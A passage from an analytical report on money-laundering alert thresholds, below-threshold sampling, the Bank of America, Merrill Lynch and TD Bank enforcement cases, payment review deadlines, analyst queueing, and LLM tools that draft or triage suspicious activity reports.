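The two closed bands also differ widely, although they average 0.5%. At €35 a review, finding each suspicious case would cost about €2,700 in the 25–39 band and €35,000 in the 0–24 band. These figures assume that analysts recognise every suspicious case, and they leave out the harm to innocent customers whom analysts wrongly report. A bank that puts the cost of a missed case at €10,000 should probably lower its threshold to 25 and leave the lowest band closed. The break-even formula is more exact because it includes the reviewer's mistakes.

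### What a sample can prove

A real bank doesn't know that its closed alerts contain 30 suspicious cases, so it has to estimate the number. Suppose analysts spend 150 hours on a random sample of 300 closed alerts and find nothing suspicious. If the true share of suspicious alerts were p, the chance of that result would be:

(1 − p)^300

If the share of missed cases were 1%, the sample would contain none about 5% of the time. A bank that finds none can therefore be 95% confident that the share is below about 1%, but 1% of 6,000 is 60 missed cases a month, twice the true number. A quick way to get the same limit is to divide three by the size of a sample that contained no missed cases.

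At the true rate of 0.5%, the chance of finding nothing is 0.995^300, or about 22%. So in more than one month in five, the bank would find nothing even though it had missed 30 cases.

The opposite mistake is to demand a perfect result. If a bank tolerates a rate of 1% but requires no findings in 300 closed alerts, a system with a true rate of 0.5% would fail 78% of the time. The bank could instead review 1,700 closed alerts and accept up to ten findings, which would still give 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. The same system would then pass about three times in four. This review would take 850 hours, more than a quarter of the time that automatic closure saves in a month. The bank could spread the work by reviewing 300 alerts a month for six months, if it is willing to assume that the rate stays the same.

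The bank can improve the check without reviewing more alerts by sampling more heavily where misses are likely. If 200 of the 300 alerts come from the 25–39 band and 100 from the lowest band, the chance of finding no misses falls from 22% to about 7%. The bank must weight each band's results by the band's size when it estimates total misses, because the sample no longer has the same mix of bands as the closed alerts.

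Repeating a failed test can produce a pass by luck. If the bank reruns the 300-alert test after each failure, up to three attempts in all, its chance of getting at least one result with no findings rises from 22% to 53%. A second sample is still useful if the bank adds it to the first and counts the findings in both.

### Risk bands and automatic closure

A bank can vary the depth of review by band. It might send alerts above 80 straight to experienced analysts, give those from 40 to 79 the normal review and close those below 25 automatically. Alerts in the 25–39 band could get a five-minute look at the customer's record and latest payments. These checks would take 167 hours a month. If they found half of the 26 suspicious cases, they would take about 13 hours per case found, close to the figure for the 40–59 band.

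Some alerts should go to a person whatever their score. A bank can exempt staff referrals from automatic closure, since the rules may score them at zero, as they did at one bank in the ACPR's workshops. It can also exempt alerts about customers it has reported before or the police have asked about, and alerts that show signs of terrorist financing, because few banks would accept any known rate of missed cases there.

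The bank should also be able to reopen closed alerts. If a sample reveals too many suspicious cases, the other alerts closed in the same period probably contain more, and the bank needs to reopen them. It can do this only if it has kept the alerts, their scores and the version of the rules that closed them. From July 2027, EU firms must record their assessments anyway.

### Bank of America's 20-point threshold

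Bank of America, the second-largest bank in the United States, kept a threshold for years after its own tests showed that it was too high. On 13 October 2026, FinCEN fined the bank $1.2 billion, which the U.S. Treasury described as the third-largest penalty in its history. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, fined it $750 million. FinCEN credited that sum against its own penalty, so the two should not be added together, according to IBTimes UK's *Bank of America Faces Massive Penalties* (2026). The bank also agreed to pay $11.6 million for apparent sanctions violations.

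In FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026), the bank admitted that it wilfully violated the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US anti-money-laundering law, from January 2018 to July 2025. In civil cases under this act, "wilfully" includes reckless disregard, so the admission does not mean that the bank intended to help launderers.

The bank's monitoring software, Event Processor, collected alerts from automated systems and from staff, grouped them by customer and gave each group points. A group that reached 20 points became a case for an investigator. Legal 500's *Record Penalty Against Bank Of America* (2026), a law-firm analysis of the order, quotes FinCEN's finding that the threshold was "initially set by stakeholder judgment", meaning that people at the bank had agreed on the number without deriving it from tests.

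If a group of events had not reached 20 points after 13 months, the software retired the oldest events without investigation, in effect closing them automatically, and formed a new group from the rest. FinCEN found that the bank gave some high-risk factors only one point each. If the points simply added up, a customer who triggered one such event a month would have had about 13 points when the oldest began to expire, and would never have become a case. Reaching 20 points would have taken a one-point event roughly every 20 days.

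The bank did test below the threshold. According to Legal 500, groups that scored just under 20 had SAR yields of 38% to 45%. The bank's own validation reports repeatedly warned about these yields and about badly chosen points. In the worked example, the band just below the threshold yields only 1.3%, and only the highest band comes close to 40%.

In 2021 the bank recalibrated the system, but the changes reduced the points overall, which tends to produce fewer cases at the same threshold. The bank framed the exercise around "case load reduction" and referred to a "permissible" loss of SARs. Any bank that uses a threshold accepts some loss, so the word "permissible" doesn't prove bad faith. But for most of the period the bank had no objective limit on missed cases, so it had no agreed point at which yields like these would force a change.

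In 2023 the bank's head of financial crimes told a senior manager to repeat a test that had exposed gaps in the controls. The second test's conclusion was that the system was "working as intended". Repeating a test can be legitimate if the first one had a specific fault, but the bank should then correct that fault and report both results.

Senior managers had received another warning. Ekonomist's *Kara para aklamaya göz yumdular*, a Turkish press report, describes internal reports from 2019 to 2023 that gave a figure of 18% to 44% for missed suspicious activity. Accounts of the OCC's order disagree about what the figure measures:

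- Crowley and Priamursky (2026), in *What A $1.2 Billion Lesson Means For Your AI Strategy*, treat it as the share of suspicious activity that the system captured but never passed to an investigator.
- Lowenstein Sandler's *AML Regulatory Roundup* (2026), which the same law firm published on the same day, treats it as the share of potentially suspicious activity for which the bank filed no report.
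- Ekonomist applies it only to activity that nobody had investigated.

However the figure is interpreted, it is far higher than the corresponding rate in the worked example, where the bank misses 6% of its suspicious cases and 0.5% of the closed alerts are suspicious.

### Lowering the threshold

The bank lowered the threshold in December 2023. ua.news' *Bank of America was fined $1.2 billion for systemic violations* (2026) reports that the bank expected the new settings to add about 16,000 investigations a month, which would require 750 more employees. When the bank applied the new settings to past activity, it found that it should have filed nearly 8,900 more reports, covering almost $4 billion, or about $450,000 each.

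The extra cases then had to wait for investigators. Crowley and Priamursky note that 200,000 alerts had nobody assigned to them in 2024. In December 2024 the OCC ordered the bank to correct unsafe or unsound practices in areas that included its monitoring models and staffing. More than a year later, the bank had completed few of the significant steps, according to *OCC Hits Bank of America With Record $750 Million Penalty* (2026), which reproduces the regulator's announcement. If a bank lowers an alert threshold without adding enough staff, the extra cases remain unread in a queue.

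A better threshold would not have fixed everything, because the system barely monitored tens of billions of dollars in deposits of money orders and similar instruments by high-risk customers. Legal 500 describes two online car-auction companies that received more than 680,000 money orders, worth over $660 million, between October 2020 and May 2025. Groups of these orders often added up to just under $3,000, the amount at which identification rules apply. The pattern fitted a known scheme in which criminals buy cars with illicit cash and export them.

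In 2022 the bank's compliance staff recommended closing the accounts of one of these companies, citing more than 100 money-laundering cases and the bank's inability to understand where the company's money came from. The team that managed the relationship objected that it was "a large and valued client", and in 2023 the bank adopted a plan to reduce the risk instead. More alerts would hardly have helped, because the reviewers had already reached the right conclusion but lacked the authority to act on it.

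According to Ekonomist, OCC examiners also looked at part of the bank's $102 billion credit-card portfolio and identified ten accounts with signs of laundering through trade. When the bank reviewed those accounts at the OCC's request, it reported hundreds of millions of dollars in suspicious transactions from five of them. Examiners who know what to look for can find more in a small sample than they would by selecting accounts at random, but a sample chosen this way cannot show how common the problem is.

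Khaama Press' *Bank of America Faces $1.21 Billion in US Penalties Over Suspicious Transactions* reports the bank's response that it had devoted substantial money and staff to the regulators' concerns. This may be true of the later years without contradicting the findings, since most of the threshold evidence dates from before December 2023.

### Merrill Lynch and the duty to act on tests

Merrill Lynch, a broker owned by Bank of America, relied on the same software. In June 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) fined it $7.5 million for failing to file SARs between April 2020 and September 2024. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2026) reports that Merrill and the bank regularly reviewed samples of groups below the 20-point threshold, and that some of those groups had higher estimated yields than groups at or above it. The scores therefore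 ranked some customers in the wrong order, which lowering the threshold alone would not correct.

The unreported activity involved hundreds of millions of dollars. It included cash transactions that customers appeared to have split to avoid reporting rules, transfers to or from high-risk places, and transfers in large round sums. Some of the customers had been the subject of earlier SARs, and simply exempting alerts on such customers from automatic closure would have caught these cases.

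The SEC concluded from the sampling that Merrill "knew, suspected or had reason to suspect" that some uninvestigated groups would lead to SARs. Merrill settled without admitting the findings, so no court has tested this reasoning. A broker could object that the duty to report concerns particular transactions, while a sample shows only that some groups are suspicious, not which ones. The objection is stronger at a yield of 0.5% than at 40%, because few people would expect a firm to investigate 200 customers to find one who is suspicious.

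A strict reading of the SEC's reasoning would rule out tolerating any missed cases, since every threshold leaves some suspicious cases below it. US regulators do not seem to go that far. The FFIEC's manual acknowledges that no bank can detect everything, and Legal 500, drawing on the Bank of America order, advises banks to set an objective tolerance for missed cases.

A firm might respond to this reasoning by stopping its tests, so that it has no reason to suspect anything. This would be a poor defence for a bank, because US rules separately require independent testing of its anti-money-laundering programme. It is safer for a firm to decide before each test what yield would make it lower the threshold, and how soon it would do so.

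Merrill was also responsible for its own reports, although its parent company ran the software. The SEC had brought cases against Merrill in 2017 and 2023 for failing to file SARs. A firm that buys monitoring from its parent or a supplier should see the below-threshold results for its own customers, because a good average across the group can hide a bad result in one business.

### How staffing came to set the threshold

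FinCEN found that the bank's managers had focused on resources instead of fixing the problem, and that the bank had probably saved hundreds of millions of dollars in compliance costs. The staffing estimate supports the savings finding. With 16,000 investigations a month, 750 people would each handle about 21, or roughly one per working day. If each employee cost $100,000 a year, the bank avoided $75 million a year by not changing the threshold, or $450 million from January 2018 to December 2023.

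On those assumptions, a bank that thought it had less than a 37% chance of a $1.2 billion penalty would save money on average by understaffing, not counting the costs of repairing the system and the bank's reputation.

The published findings do not show that anyone originally based the 20-point threshold on the number of investigators. Staffing influenced the threshold later, when the bank recalibrated the system to reduce cases and kept the threshold despite the yields from alerts below it.

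A bank should base its threshold on the cost of a review, as in the break-even formula, and not on the number of analysts it already employs, because it can change that number. In the worked example, a bank might conclude that it should review all alerts above 25 but have staff only for those above 40. It should then report to its board that it is missing 26 more suspicious cases a month than it considers acceptable, and that reviewing the additional alerts would take 1,000 hours. The board can then hire people or accept the risk openly, a choice it would not face if staff quietly raised the threshold to 40.

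Another warning sign is a high share of investigations prompted by outside events, such as police inquiries and subpoenas. For several years, such events prompted more than a third of Bank of America's investigations. No share is obviously right, because a bank with good police contacts will also receive many inquiries. But a rising share, together with high yields below the threshold, suggests that the bank's own monitoring is missing cases.

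### The cost of reviewing too much

A bank that fears a similar penalty may lower its threshold until it misses almost nothing. In the worked example, reviewing the 6,000 closed alerts would take 3,000 hours and find at most 30 suspicious cases, or at least 100 hours per case. If analysts wrongly reported 2% of the innocent customers, they would send the financial intelligence unit about 119 unnecessary reports. Reviewing the closed alerts would also leave analysts less time for the alerts with a 40% yield.

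Both caution and carelessness can lead banks to file reports of little use. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and an analyst may file a suspicious activity report (SAR) on any customer who pays in slightly less, just to be safe. Gibson Dunn's *2025 Year-End Developments in Anti-Money Laundering* notes guidance that transactions near that amount do not automatically require a SAR. The bank still has to judge whether the customer was trying to avoid the rule, and a shop that takes $9,500 on a busy Saturday may not be. Delay can also make reports less useful. In the Treasury's view, Bank of America left suspicious activity uninvestigated for so long that some of its reports had limited value to law enforcement.

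Bank of America has also had to compensate customers for controls that were too strict, because its fraud filters wrongly denied people unemployment benefits during the pandemic. Visbanking's *CFPB and OCC Fine BoA $225 Million* reports that the bank must pay them the money, plus compensation for harm they suffered while their accounts were frozen. The case shows that the same bank could be too strict in one system and too lax in another. Because it involved fraud controls, it doesn't show how often money-laundering alerts wrongly deny customers their money.

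US authorities have also begun to ask why banks close accounts. Prosecutors reportedly subpoenaed banks for the names of customers who said they had lost their accounts unfairly, and for the reasons the accounts were closed, according to Gibson Dunn's *Mid-Year Developments in Anti-Money Laundering in 2026* (2026). A bank can reduce the risk of such inquiries by deciding whether to report a customer separately from whether to close the account. FinCEN accepts closer monitoring or limits on certain products as alternatives to closure.

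Regulators usually punish banks more heavily for missing cases than for raising needless alerts, so a bank that wants to know how needless alerts affect customers has to measure this itself. When it tests a threshold, it can record how many sampled customers in each band faced questions, delays or account restrictions and turned out to be innocent, alongside the number of reports the band produced.

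### Why past decisions are imperfect training data

Banks that use machine learning to rank alerts often train the model on analysts' past decisions. They label an alert suspicious if it led to a report and innocent if it was closed, so the labels record only the analysts' opinions.

Even good analysts produce many wrong labels when most alerts are innocent. Suppose they read the 4,000 alerts above the threshold, recognise 80% of the 470 suspicious ones and wrongly report 2% of the others. They will report 447 alerts, of which 71 are innocent, and miss 94 suspicious ones. A model that reproduced these decisions perfectly would repeat the mistakes, so it could score very well against past decisions while being no better at finding laundering than the analysts it learned from.

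Alerts below the threshold have no labels. If the bank treats them as innocent, the model learns that customers who resemble them are safe. At Bank of America, this would have taught a model to ignore groups that scored just under 20, although tests showed that about four in ten deserved a report. The new model would then have appeared to confirm the old threshold.

Labels also depend on why an investigation started. When police inquiries prompt many cases, the people labelled as launderers are disproportionately those the police already knew about, and a model trained on these cases may be poor at finding others. Legal 500 reports that Bank of America based customer risk ratings on subpoenas instead of its own assessment, which would have the same effect if a model were trained on those ratings.

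A single decision can also affect many later cases. Crowley and Priamursky describe a system at the bank that automatically released payments when an alert matched criteria from one that an analyst had cleared as a false positive. If the analyst had cleared the first payment by mistake, later matching payments went through without review. A model spreads errors similarly but less visibly, because nobody can trace its score to a single decision.

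Seeing the algorithm's score before deciding also distorts analysts' labels, because analysts partly copy the score. If a bank retrains the model on those labels, the model's new scores may match its earlier ones more closely each year.

Random samples from below-threshold testing provide better training data, especially if two analysts judge each case without seeing the score. If the bank samples 300 of 6,000 closed alerts, it can give each a weight of 20 in training so that the sample represents all 6,000. But if only one or two of the 300 prove suspicious, the model will have very few suspicious examples to learn from, and the bank may need to pool a year of samples before retraining. It should label the closed alerts it did not sample "not reviewed" instead of "innocent".

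## Fitting human review to deadlines and staff limits

A lower threshold sends more cases to analysts, and each case has its own deadline. An instant transfer in euros must be completed within ten seconds, which is too short for an analyst to review it. A suspicious activity report in the United States is due within 30 days, a deadline a team can meet only if its queue is short enough.

### How much time each rule leaves

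Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/886* (2024), an instant transfer must reach the recipient's account within ten seconds of the payer's bank receiving the order, at any hour of any day. Banks in the euro area have had to receive these transfers since January 2025 and to send them since October 2025. If the payer's bank gets no confirmation within ten seconds, it must immediately return the money to the payer's account, so a check that takes longer than that has the same effect as a refusal. The professional fraud analysts in the experiments described earlier took 43 to 79 seconds per payment.

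The EU changed sanctions screening for this reason. Banks used to screen the payer and the recipient of each transfer against the EU's asset-freeze lists. Most matches were false, but nobody could investigate them in ten seconds, so banks rejected the payments. Since January 2025, banks that offer instant transfers have had to check their own customers at least once a day, and immediately after any change to the lists. They must not repeat this check during the transfer. Banks can still check for money laundering or apply other sanctions during a transfer, but the regulation gives them no extra time.

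UK law gives banks more time to review suspicious payments. *The Payment Services Regulations 2017* normally require the payer's bank to deliver a payment by the end of the next business day. Since an October 2024 amendment, the bank can wait until the end of the fourth business day if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer. For an order received on Monday, the bank must establish those grounds and tell the payer about the delay by the end of Tuesday. It can then hold the payment until the end of Friday, but only to contact the payer or others who can help it decide whether to make the payment.

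According to the UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024), an unusual payment is not necessarily suspicious, and a bank needs facts to support its suspicion before using this power. A high score for unusual behaviour may therefore not be enough. If nobody reads Monday's alert until Wednesday, the bank can no longer delay the payment.

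The power also doesn't apply when the bank suspects the payer, for example of laundering their own money. Anti-money-laundering law then governs the payment, and the bank can ask the National Crime Agency for a defence against prosecution for handling money it suspects is criminal.

Suspicion reports leave reviewers the most time. US banks must generally file within 30 calendar days of first detecting facts that may justify a report, according to FinCEN's 2024 order against TD Bank. EU and UK law require prompt reports but don't set a fixed number of days.

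Leaving alerts unread would give a US bank more time to report if detection began only when an analyst read the alert, as a bank might argue. FinCEN blamed TD Bank's late reports on its unread alerts.

| Task | Time allowed | Can a person decide first? |
|---|---|---|
| Complete an instant transfer in euros | 10 seconds | No |
| Check customers against EU asset-freeze lists | At least daily, and at once after a change | Yes, because no transfer is waiting |
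| Deliver an ordinary UK payment | End of the next business day | Yes, if an analyst sees it that day or the next |
| Deliver a UK payment after suspected fraud against the payer | End of the fourth business day | Yes |
| File a suspicious activity report in the US | Generally 30 calendar days | Yes |

### When nobody can act in time

A bank that cannot review a payment in time can let it through, refuse it, limit its size or check the customer in advance. If the law allows a delay, the bank can also hold the payment automatically until an analyst reviews it.

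Suppose software flags 1,000 payments a day of €2,000 each, and 20 of them are fraudulent. The bank can recover 9% of a completed fraudulent payment, the rate in Brazil's Pix system. Its analysts stop half of the fraudulent payments they review and wrongly stop 2% of the honest ones.

| Choice | Daily loss to fraud | Effect on the 980 honest customers |
|---|---|---|
| Let the payments go and review them later | €36,400 | None |
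| Refuse every flagged payment | €0, if nobody sends the money another way | All must find another way to pay |
| Hold every flagged payment and review it | €18,200 | All wait, and the bank then refuses about 20 |
| Limit each customer to €500 a day | €9,100 | All can send only a quarter of the money that day |

Reviewing a payment after it is sent does not delay honest customers' payments. The review can help the bank stop the next payment or file a report, but it rarely recovers the money already sent.

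Refusing every flagged payment stops the most fraud in theory, but it also blocks 49 legitimate payments for each fraudulent one. Some victims will also try again, and firms told the FCA that a customer who trusts the fraudster may send the money through another bank. The FCA's guidance therefore lets banks use a delay to talk the customer out of the payment.

A hold is usually reversible, because the bank can release the payment as soon as an analyst clears it. The FCA expects banks to do this rather than wait until the fourth day. During the hold, the money stays in the customer's account and earns interest, but the customer cannot spend it. The bank must refund any interest or charges that the delay causes, including a third party's late-payment fee. It need not compensate the customer for wider losses, such as a missed investment, so even a short hold can do an honest customer lasting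 harm.

Holds also create work. The FCA expects that a bank will probably need staff whom customers can reach immediately, for example by phone. If half of the 980 honest customers call and each call takes six minutes, the bank needs 49 hours of staff time a day, not counting time spent investigating fraud. The FCA also wants banks to record why they delayed each payment, for how long, and whether they completed it. A bank can use these records to calculate how many honest payments it holds for each fraud it stops.

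In the FCA's view, the recipient's bank may instead hold the money if releasing it would break the law on money laundering or terrorist financing. The bank may also hold it if, for reasons outside the bank's control, its nominated officer cannot yet tell whether releasing it would break that law. Those reasons could include waiting for information from the police or the payer's bank, but probably not a backlog in the bank's own team.

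Limits reduce the loss from each fraud without anyone having to recognise it. They also affect customers whose payments raise no suspicion, such as someone paying a builder. Under the EU regulation, banks must let customers set a daily or per-payment limit for instant transfers on request. Customers can change the limit at any time before they place an order, so a fraudster may persuade a victim to raise it. A per-payment limit is weaker than a daily one, because the victim can send several smaller payments.

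Checking in advance works best when the risk lies in who the customer is. Suppose a customer shares a name with someone on an asset-freeze list and makes 30 transfers a month. Screening each transfer produces 30 false matches, while a daily customer check needs only one investigation if the bank records why the match is false. But then only the customer's own bank checks that customer, so the other bank in a transfer can no longer catch the first bank's mistakes.

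The EU also has payers check transfers before the ten seconds begin. Since October 2025, euro-area banks have had to compare the recipient's name with the account number and warn the payer of a mismatch before authorisation. The payer can take as long as they like to decide. The name check can catch a mistyped number or a false name, but not a fraudster who gives the real name on the account.

### Why a nearly full team is slow

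Even when the law leaves days for a review, a case may spend most of them in a queue. The simplest model of a queue gives the average time from a case's arrival to its closure:

average time = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

Capacity is the number of cases the team can close in a day. If the team is busy for a share ρ of its time, it has ρ / (1 − ρ) cases open on average. A team with a capacity of 100 cases a day that receives 90 is busy 90% of the time, so it has nine cases open on average. Each case stays open for an average of 0.1 day, which is the nine open cases divided by the 90 daily arrivals.

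| Arrivals a day | Average time | Open cases | Cases that take more than a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0.1 day | 9 | Almost none |
| 95 | 0.2 day | 19 | 0.7% |
| 98 | 0.5 day | 49 | 14% |
| 99 | 1 day | 99 | 37% |

Going from 90 to 99 arrivals a day increases the work by 10% but makes the average time ten times as long, because cases arrive unevenly. A team with spare time catches up after a busy morning, but a team with almost none is still working through Monday's cases when Tuesday's arrive. At 101 arrivals a day, the formula no longer applies, because the backlog grows by one case a day for as long as the extra arrivals continue.

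The model assumes that:

- cases arrive at random and independently of each other
- review times vary widely, with many short reviews and a few long ones
- the team works like one fast analyst who takes cases in order of arrival
- average arrivals and capacity stay the same
- nobody abandons a case.

Monitoring software often produces a day's alerts in one overnight batch, which makes the average wait longer than the formula gives. The formula also underestimates the time for a team of ten analysts who each need a tenth of a day per case, because they cannot finish a case faster by sharing it. Their average time is about 0.17 day at 90 arrivals, not 0.1, although the difference is small at 99 arrivals. The formula is therefore more useful for identifying when delays will rise sharply than for predicting an exact wait.

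A team can answer quickly only if its staff are often idle. For example, a team that can handle 100 cases in an eight-hour day can accept only about four a day if it wants to close cases in five minutes on average. A manager who judges that team by the number of cases it closes will think it is badly overstaffed.

### Urgent payments and routine alerts

Most banks cannot afford to keep a separate team idle for urgent cases, but they can review those cases first. Suppose a team receives ten held payments and 85 routine alerts a day. If it handles them in order of arrival, each case takes 96 minutes on average from arrival to decision. If analysts put a routine alert aside whenever a held payment arrives, a payment takes about five minutes and a routine alert about 107.

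This works because there are few urgent cases. With 60 held payments and 39 routine alerts a day, the payments would take 12 minutes, but the routine alerts would take two and a half days. If total arrivals exceeded capacity, the backlog would consist entirely of routine alerts, where no customer is waiting on the phone to complain.

The routine queue therefore needs a limit on how long alerts can wait. A US bank could give priority to any alert still open after 15 days, leaving time to investigate and write a report within the 30-day deadline. Analysts can take newer alerts in order of score, highest first. Without the age limit, a low-scoring alert might never be reviewed, because higher-scoring ones would keep arriving ahead of it.

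Banks need a rule for what happens to a held payment when time runs out. Some firms asked the FCA what to do if they were still suspicious on the fourth day but had found no further evidence. The FCA replied that a delay does not change the conditions under which a bank may refuse a payment. A bank should therefore settle in advance who decides whether to refuse a payment and what evidence they need, because an analyst who has to work this out at the deadline may release the payment.

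### TD Bank's backlogs

TD Bank's backlogs lasted for years after its managers had identified the cause. Most of the details come from FinCEN's order. The bank settled the case, admitted the facts in its separate criminal plea, and neither admitted nor denied the rest.

In 2016 the head of the bank's investigations unit reported that the unit was short more than a dozen full-time employees, but recommended waiting before hiring. In 2018 the bank had a backlog of over 70,000 alerts, and about 3,000 investigations and subpoena responses were overdue. Fewer than 60% of alerts met the bank's own standard for timely review. During the backlogs, the bank filed more than 6,000 suspicious activity reports late, covering over $500 million.

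TD Bank tried several remedies:

- **Contractors and overtime.** The bank hired contractors in 2018 to "gradually reduce" the backlog, but thousands of alerts still went uninvestigated for almost a year. Employees complained that the contractors' poor work created more confusion.
- **Less thorough reviews.** In 2019 a senior executive called the staffing situation "really concerning". The global head of anti-money laundering responded partly by looking for ways to "scale back review or investigative rigor".
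- **Fewer alerts.** Early tests of the monitoring rules concentrated on reducing false positives. Staff also knew that updating the list of high-risk countries would produce more alerts and described this as a poor use of resources.
- **Fewer referrals.** Managers told branch staff to stop reporting some customers for up to six months because an investigation was already open. Some employees concluded that the customers' activity was acceptable.
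- **Permanent staff.** The investigations backlog returned to an acceptable level in 2020, after the bank hired more full-time employees, paid overtime and improved its procedures.

The improvement did not solve the staffing problem. The bank had fewer anti-money-laundering staff in 2022 than in 2020, although alerts had continued to rise. It nearly doubled the number of these staff in the six months to May 2024, when it was already under investigation.

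Clearing the alerts also moved the queue to the next team. Investigators' requests to close accounts rose by 62.5% in early 2019, but until about that summer, one person reviewed all the requests for retail accounts. From 2018 to 2021, customers whose accounts were waiting for closure received more than $5 billion, or over $250,000 per account on average. One of them, a brokerage based in Ecuador, kept its accounts for about nine months after investigators asked the bank to close them. A bank that adds investigators therefore needs to check that the teams that receive their cases can handle the increase.

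FinCEN fined the bank $1.3 billion and found that it had failed to report suspicious transactions worth about $1.5 billion. The OCC (2024) required an independent search of past transactions for unreported activity and an explanation of how the bank was allocating resources to the corrective work.

TD Bank is the best-documented case, but regulators have acted against other firms too. In March 2026 FinCEN fined the broker Canaccord Genuity $80 million. According to Gibson Dunn, FinCEN found that Canaccord's anti-money-laundering programme had too few resources for its risks and that the firm failed to report suspicious activity on time. The OCC also ordered Community Federal Savings Bank, whose payments business had outgrown its controls, to have a consultant review its past reporting.

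### Catching up without rushing

The queue formula shows why managers are tempted to shorten reviews. If a team of ten receives 99 alerts a day and can close 100, shortening each review by 10% raises its capacity to 111 and cuts the average time from an alert's arrival to its closure from a day to 0.08 day. Hiring an eleventh analyst raises capacity to 110 and cuts that time to 0.09 day.

The shorter reviews avoid the expense of another analyst but may cause the team to miss more suspicious cases. If 5% of the alerts are suspicious and hurried analysts recognise 70% of them instead of 80%, the team misses about 124 more suspicious cases in a year of 250 working days. If an analyst costs €60,000 a year, hiring one to avoid these misses would cost about €480 per case.

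The ten-point drop is an assumption. A time limit made people less accurate in the fake-review experiment described earlier, but FinCEN's order does not give an error rate for TD Bank's reviews. It does describe staff closing alerts about a group of precious-metals companies if the other party's name contained a word such as "jewels", because they assumed the transactions were ordinary trade. This shortcut was part of the reason the bank missed or misreported about $200 million of the group's suspicious transactions. FinCEN does not blame the shortcut on haste.

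Temporary staff can clear a backlog but not fix a permanent shortage. A team that can review 100 cases a day and receives 95 needs 200 working days to clear a backlog of 1,000. Contractors who review another 50 cases a day would cut this to about 18 days. If the team receives 105 cases a day, however, the backlog starts growing again on the day the contractors leave. American Banker's *How staffing inadequacies are driving AML troubles* describes banks that hire contractors after a regulator's order and let people go once they have caught up.

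A bank that is clearing a backlog should have one group of analysts review new alerts and another review old ones. If analysts worked through a 70-day backlog in order of arrival, they would read every new alert 70 days late. With separate groups, the bank can review new alerts on time. The group on old alerts can start with the highest scores, since all of those alerts are already late.

If a bank cannot hire enough people, it can raise the alert threshold or close low-scoring alerts automatically, provided it acts on the results of its below-threshold tests. Bank of America failed to do so for years. An unread backlog also excludes cases from review, but by date instead of risk, and the bank has no estimate of what it is missing.

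A rule that FinCEN proposed in April 2026 would give US banks more freedom to make such choices. According to Gibson Dunn, supervisors would not second-guess a bank's reasonable decisions about allocating resources by risk. This could protect a bank that tests its lowest-scoring alerts and decides to stop reading them, but a bank would find it much harder to defend 70,000 alerts left unread without any such decision.

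## Reviewing money-laundering cases prepared by AI

A bank with too few analysts can also spend less time on each case by having a large language model (LLM) prepare it. The LLM can read a customer's file, search for more records, propose an explanation and draft the report, which the analyst then checks. This saves time only if checking a draft is quicker than writing one, and it is safe only if the analyst still finds the errors.

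### How the software investigates an alert

Most of these systems combine several agents, which are LLM programs that can choose and run searches as well as write. Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Investigator AI*, describe a system that drafts SARs in roughly these steps:

1. Software summarises the transactions, account details and customer records, and masks confidential details before any text goes to an outside LLM.
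2. Machine-learning models estimate which crimes the activity resembles, such as a romance scam or the use of money mules.
3. A planning agent starts the specialised agents that suit those crimes. One examines the speed and size of payments, another the countries involved and another the customer's messages.
4. A further agent searches outside sources, such as news reports and sanctions lists.
5. A drafting agent turns the findings into a narrative.
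6. A validation agent compares the draft with the other agents' findings and the original data, and sends any problems to the investigator.
7. The investigator corrects and completes the draft.

The system chooses likely crimes in step 2, and that choice determines what it looks for afterwards. None of the specialised agents the paper lists has the task of finding an innocent explanation. This may matter little if an analyst has already decided to report the customer, but it is a serious gap if the software also recommends whether to close the alert.

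### Making the software cite its evidence

Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026), in *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, tested a system that recommends how to handle money-laundering alerts. For each alert, software collects a small bundle of records, each with an identifier: bank policies, customer details, the reason for the alert, transactions and similar past cases. The LLM recommends dismissing, monitoring or escalating the alert, and must cite records from the bundle to support its claims. It must also list the evidence against its recommendation and the facts it lacks.

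A separate program then checks that every cited record exists and that amounts and dates match. If any check fails, the LLM has to correct the draft.

The system also runs what the paper calls counterfactual checks. It may change one fact, such as the risk rating of the company that received a payment, and see whether the recommendation changes as it should. It may also remove a record that the draft cited and run the LLM again. If the LLM still gives the same reason, that reason did not depend on the record.

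Torres and colleagues mainly used SynthAML, a public dataset of 20,000 artificial alerts and over 16 million artificial transactions modelled on data from the Danish bank Spar Nord. They trained the systems on earlier alerts and tested them on later ones.

| Method | Escalated alerts that were suspicious | Suspicious alerts escalated | Cited records that exist | Sentences their citations support | Errors in numbers | Invented policies |
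|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 18% | 78% | – | – | – | – |
| Machine learning on transaction networks | 46% | 71% | – | – | – | – |
| LLM alone | 31% | 60% | 62% | 54% | 11% | 14% |
| LLM with a bundle of records | 49% | 73% | 96% | 83% | 6% | 5% |
| LLM with records and "what if" tests | 53% | 75% | 98% | 88% | 3% | 2% |

The LLM alone did worse than ordinary machine learning, and most of its improvement came from giving it the records. For every 100 suspicious alerts, the fixed rules would catch 78 by escalating about 433 alerts in total, while the full system would catch 75 by escalating about 142. Analysts would have two-thirds fewer escalated alerts to read, but the system would miss a quarter of the suspicious ones.

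The results in the last row still leave reviewers with much to check. If 88% of sentences have adequate support and errors are independent, a ten-sentence explanation has only a 28% chance of having no unsupported sentences. Even with the "what if" tests, the LLM adjusted its explanation properly in only 76% of cases when the software removed an important record, compared with 57% for the version without the tests.

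These results may not carry over to a real bank. The transactions were artificial, and Torres and colleagues created the policy documents and past cases themselves. They do not name the LLMs, so it is unclear how current models would do. They describe a test with conflicting and incomplete records but report no result for it. No analysts reviewed the drafts. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (2026), a review of LLMs in fraud and compliance work, found that existing evaluations largely omit tests with human users and with people trying to fool the system.

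### Five errors a reviewer should look for

Invented facts often appear as precise details with no record behind them, such as a phone call in which the customer explained a payment. When Naik and colleagues gave raw case data to general models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, the models invented transactions and customer contacts even when instructed not to add anything. Correcting the drafts took up all the time saved. Those models are now old, but Torres and colleagues still found some numerical errors with their full system.

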